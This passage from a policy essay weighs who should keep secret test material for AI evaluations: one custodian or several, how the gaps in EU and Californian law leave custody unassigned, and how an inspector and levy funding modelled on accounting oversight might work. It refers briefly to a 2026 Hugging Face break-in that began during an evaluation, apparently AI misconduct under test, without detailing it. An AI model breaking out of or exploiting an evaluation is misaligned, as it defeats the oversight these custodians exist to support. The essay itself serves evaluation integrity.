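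Critics complained that antivirus companies had supplied the samples used to test their own products. The companies already had these samples, so detecting them all showed little about how a product would handle a new threat. The list also grew slowly and covered programs that copy themselves, while attackers moved on to malicious software that doesn't. Two testers, Andreas Marx and Frank Dessmann, argued in 2007 that the list had become outdated, and Virus Bulletin later added tests with newer samples.

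Defenders of the WildList could reply that it set a minimum standard for antivirus products. A product that missed a virus already known to be spreading had failed at something basic, even if catching it proved little. Published incident cases can set the same kind of minimum for AI models, since a model that repeats a known failure should fail the evaluation. Testing for new failures requires unpublished variants, and the custodian needs money to keep writing them.

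### One custodian or many

Keeping separate banks may waste less effort on writing the same things several times than supporters of a central bank often assume. The invented bank of 1,000 tasks, which supplied ten tests a month, needed 200 new tasks a month. If ten evaluators each ran one of those tests on a bank of their own, each bank would need 20 new tasks a month. The total would still be 200, because testing uses up the tasks and the amount of testing is the same.

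A federation does duplicate everything else, because each custodian needs its own secure store, exposure log and staff who can repair a scorer. Small evaluators may not manage this, and would then either drop out or use public tasks that every model has been exposed to. A central custodian could also hire specialists in subjects that no single evaluator tests often.

If evaluators keep separate task banks, averaging their results cancels out some of the errors. Suppose faulty tasks and uneven difficulty throw each bank's estimate of a model off by about 6 points, independently of the others. The average of ten banks will then be off by only about 1.9 points. With one shared bank, all ten evaluators repeat the same 6-point error and may mistake their agreement for accuracy. Separate banks help less if the evaluators hire the same writers or copy the same benchmarks.

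A federation also suits governments that won't show each other their most dangerous tasks. Singapore, for example, used its own private prompts in the double-blind test of Google's model. But members could compare their results only if they shared reference models, labelled transcripts and anchor tasks. The anchor tasks have to stay secret from developers, so even a federation needs one trusted place to keep them.

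The best custodian therefore depends on the asset. Reference models and labelled transcripts should have one custodian under international control, as biological standards do, because they exist to make results comparable and most of them needn't be secret. Governments should keep the tasks that are dangerous to publish. For ordinary secret tasks, two or three custodians with different funders seem better than one or ten. They could afford proper security, a theft from one would not expose the tasks held by the others, and each could check a surprising result from another. They would also be few enough for an outside inspector to visit every year.

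### What the law provides

Lawmakers have paid more attention to who may audit an AI system than to who keeps the tests. Article 15(2) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing who keeps them. It tells the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology authorities, which maintain standards of measurement. It covers the accuracy and robustness of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but doesn't specify who should store a benchmark, protect it or withdraw it when it is no longer useful. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint experts to do so. Either would need test material, but the article doesn't assign anyone to keep it.

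Two Californian bills from 2025 deal with AI evaluators, but neither assigns custody of test material. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would limit their conflicts of interest. Under SB 813, several certifiers could have competed for the same developers using their own tests, which would have given developers good reason to choose the certifier with the easiest tests. A shared task bank would have reduced that incentive.

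Goyal and colleagues mention federal proposals to require audits of the leading AI companies, but an audit requirement wouldn't in itself give auditors common material. They also describe a gap in the supply of incident cases. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in, the most instructive case of 2026, began during an evaluation and didn't trigger the reporting requirement, so a custodian that depended on mandatory reports would have missed it.

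The most developed proposal for oversight comes from Brundage, of AVERI, and colleagues. They want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The AI version would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A separate programme would accredit auditors at several levels and in particular specialities. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a company they audit.

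None of their eight main recommendations assigns anyone to keep test material. The accounting board doesn't keep records for its own field either. It inspects audit firms, and companies keep their own books. But its powers would suit an inspector of custodians, who could draw a random sample of tasks, compare the exposure log with evaluators' records, and read any contract with a developer. An inspector who had read the FrontierMath contract in the autumn of 2024 would have seen that one developer owned the problems.

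The accounting board's funding may be an even more useful model. It comes mainly from fees that the law imposes on listed companies and broker-dealers, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't withhold its fee. A similar levy on AI developers could support a custodian without giving any of them ownership of the tasks or a veto over disclosure. The levy would require legislation. Until it exists, a custodian that takes a developer's money has to get its independence written into the contract, including ownership of the tasks, freedom to name the funder, equal access for other developers, and a ban on training with the material.
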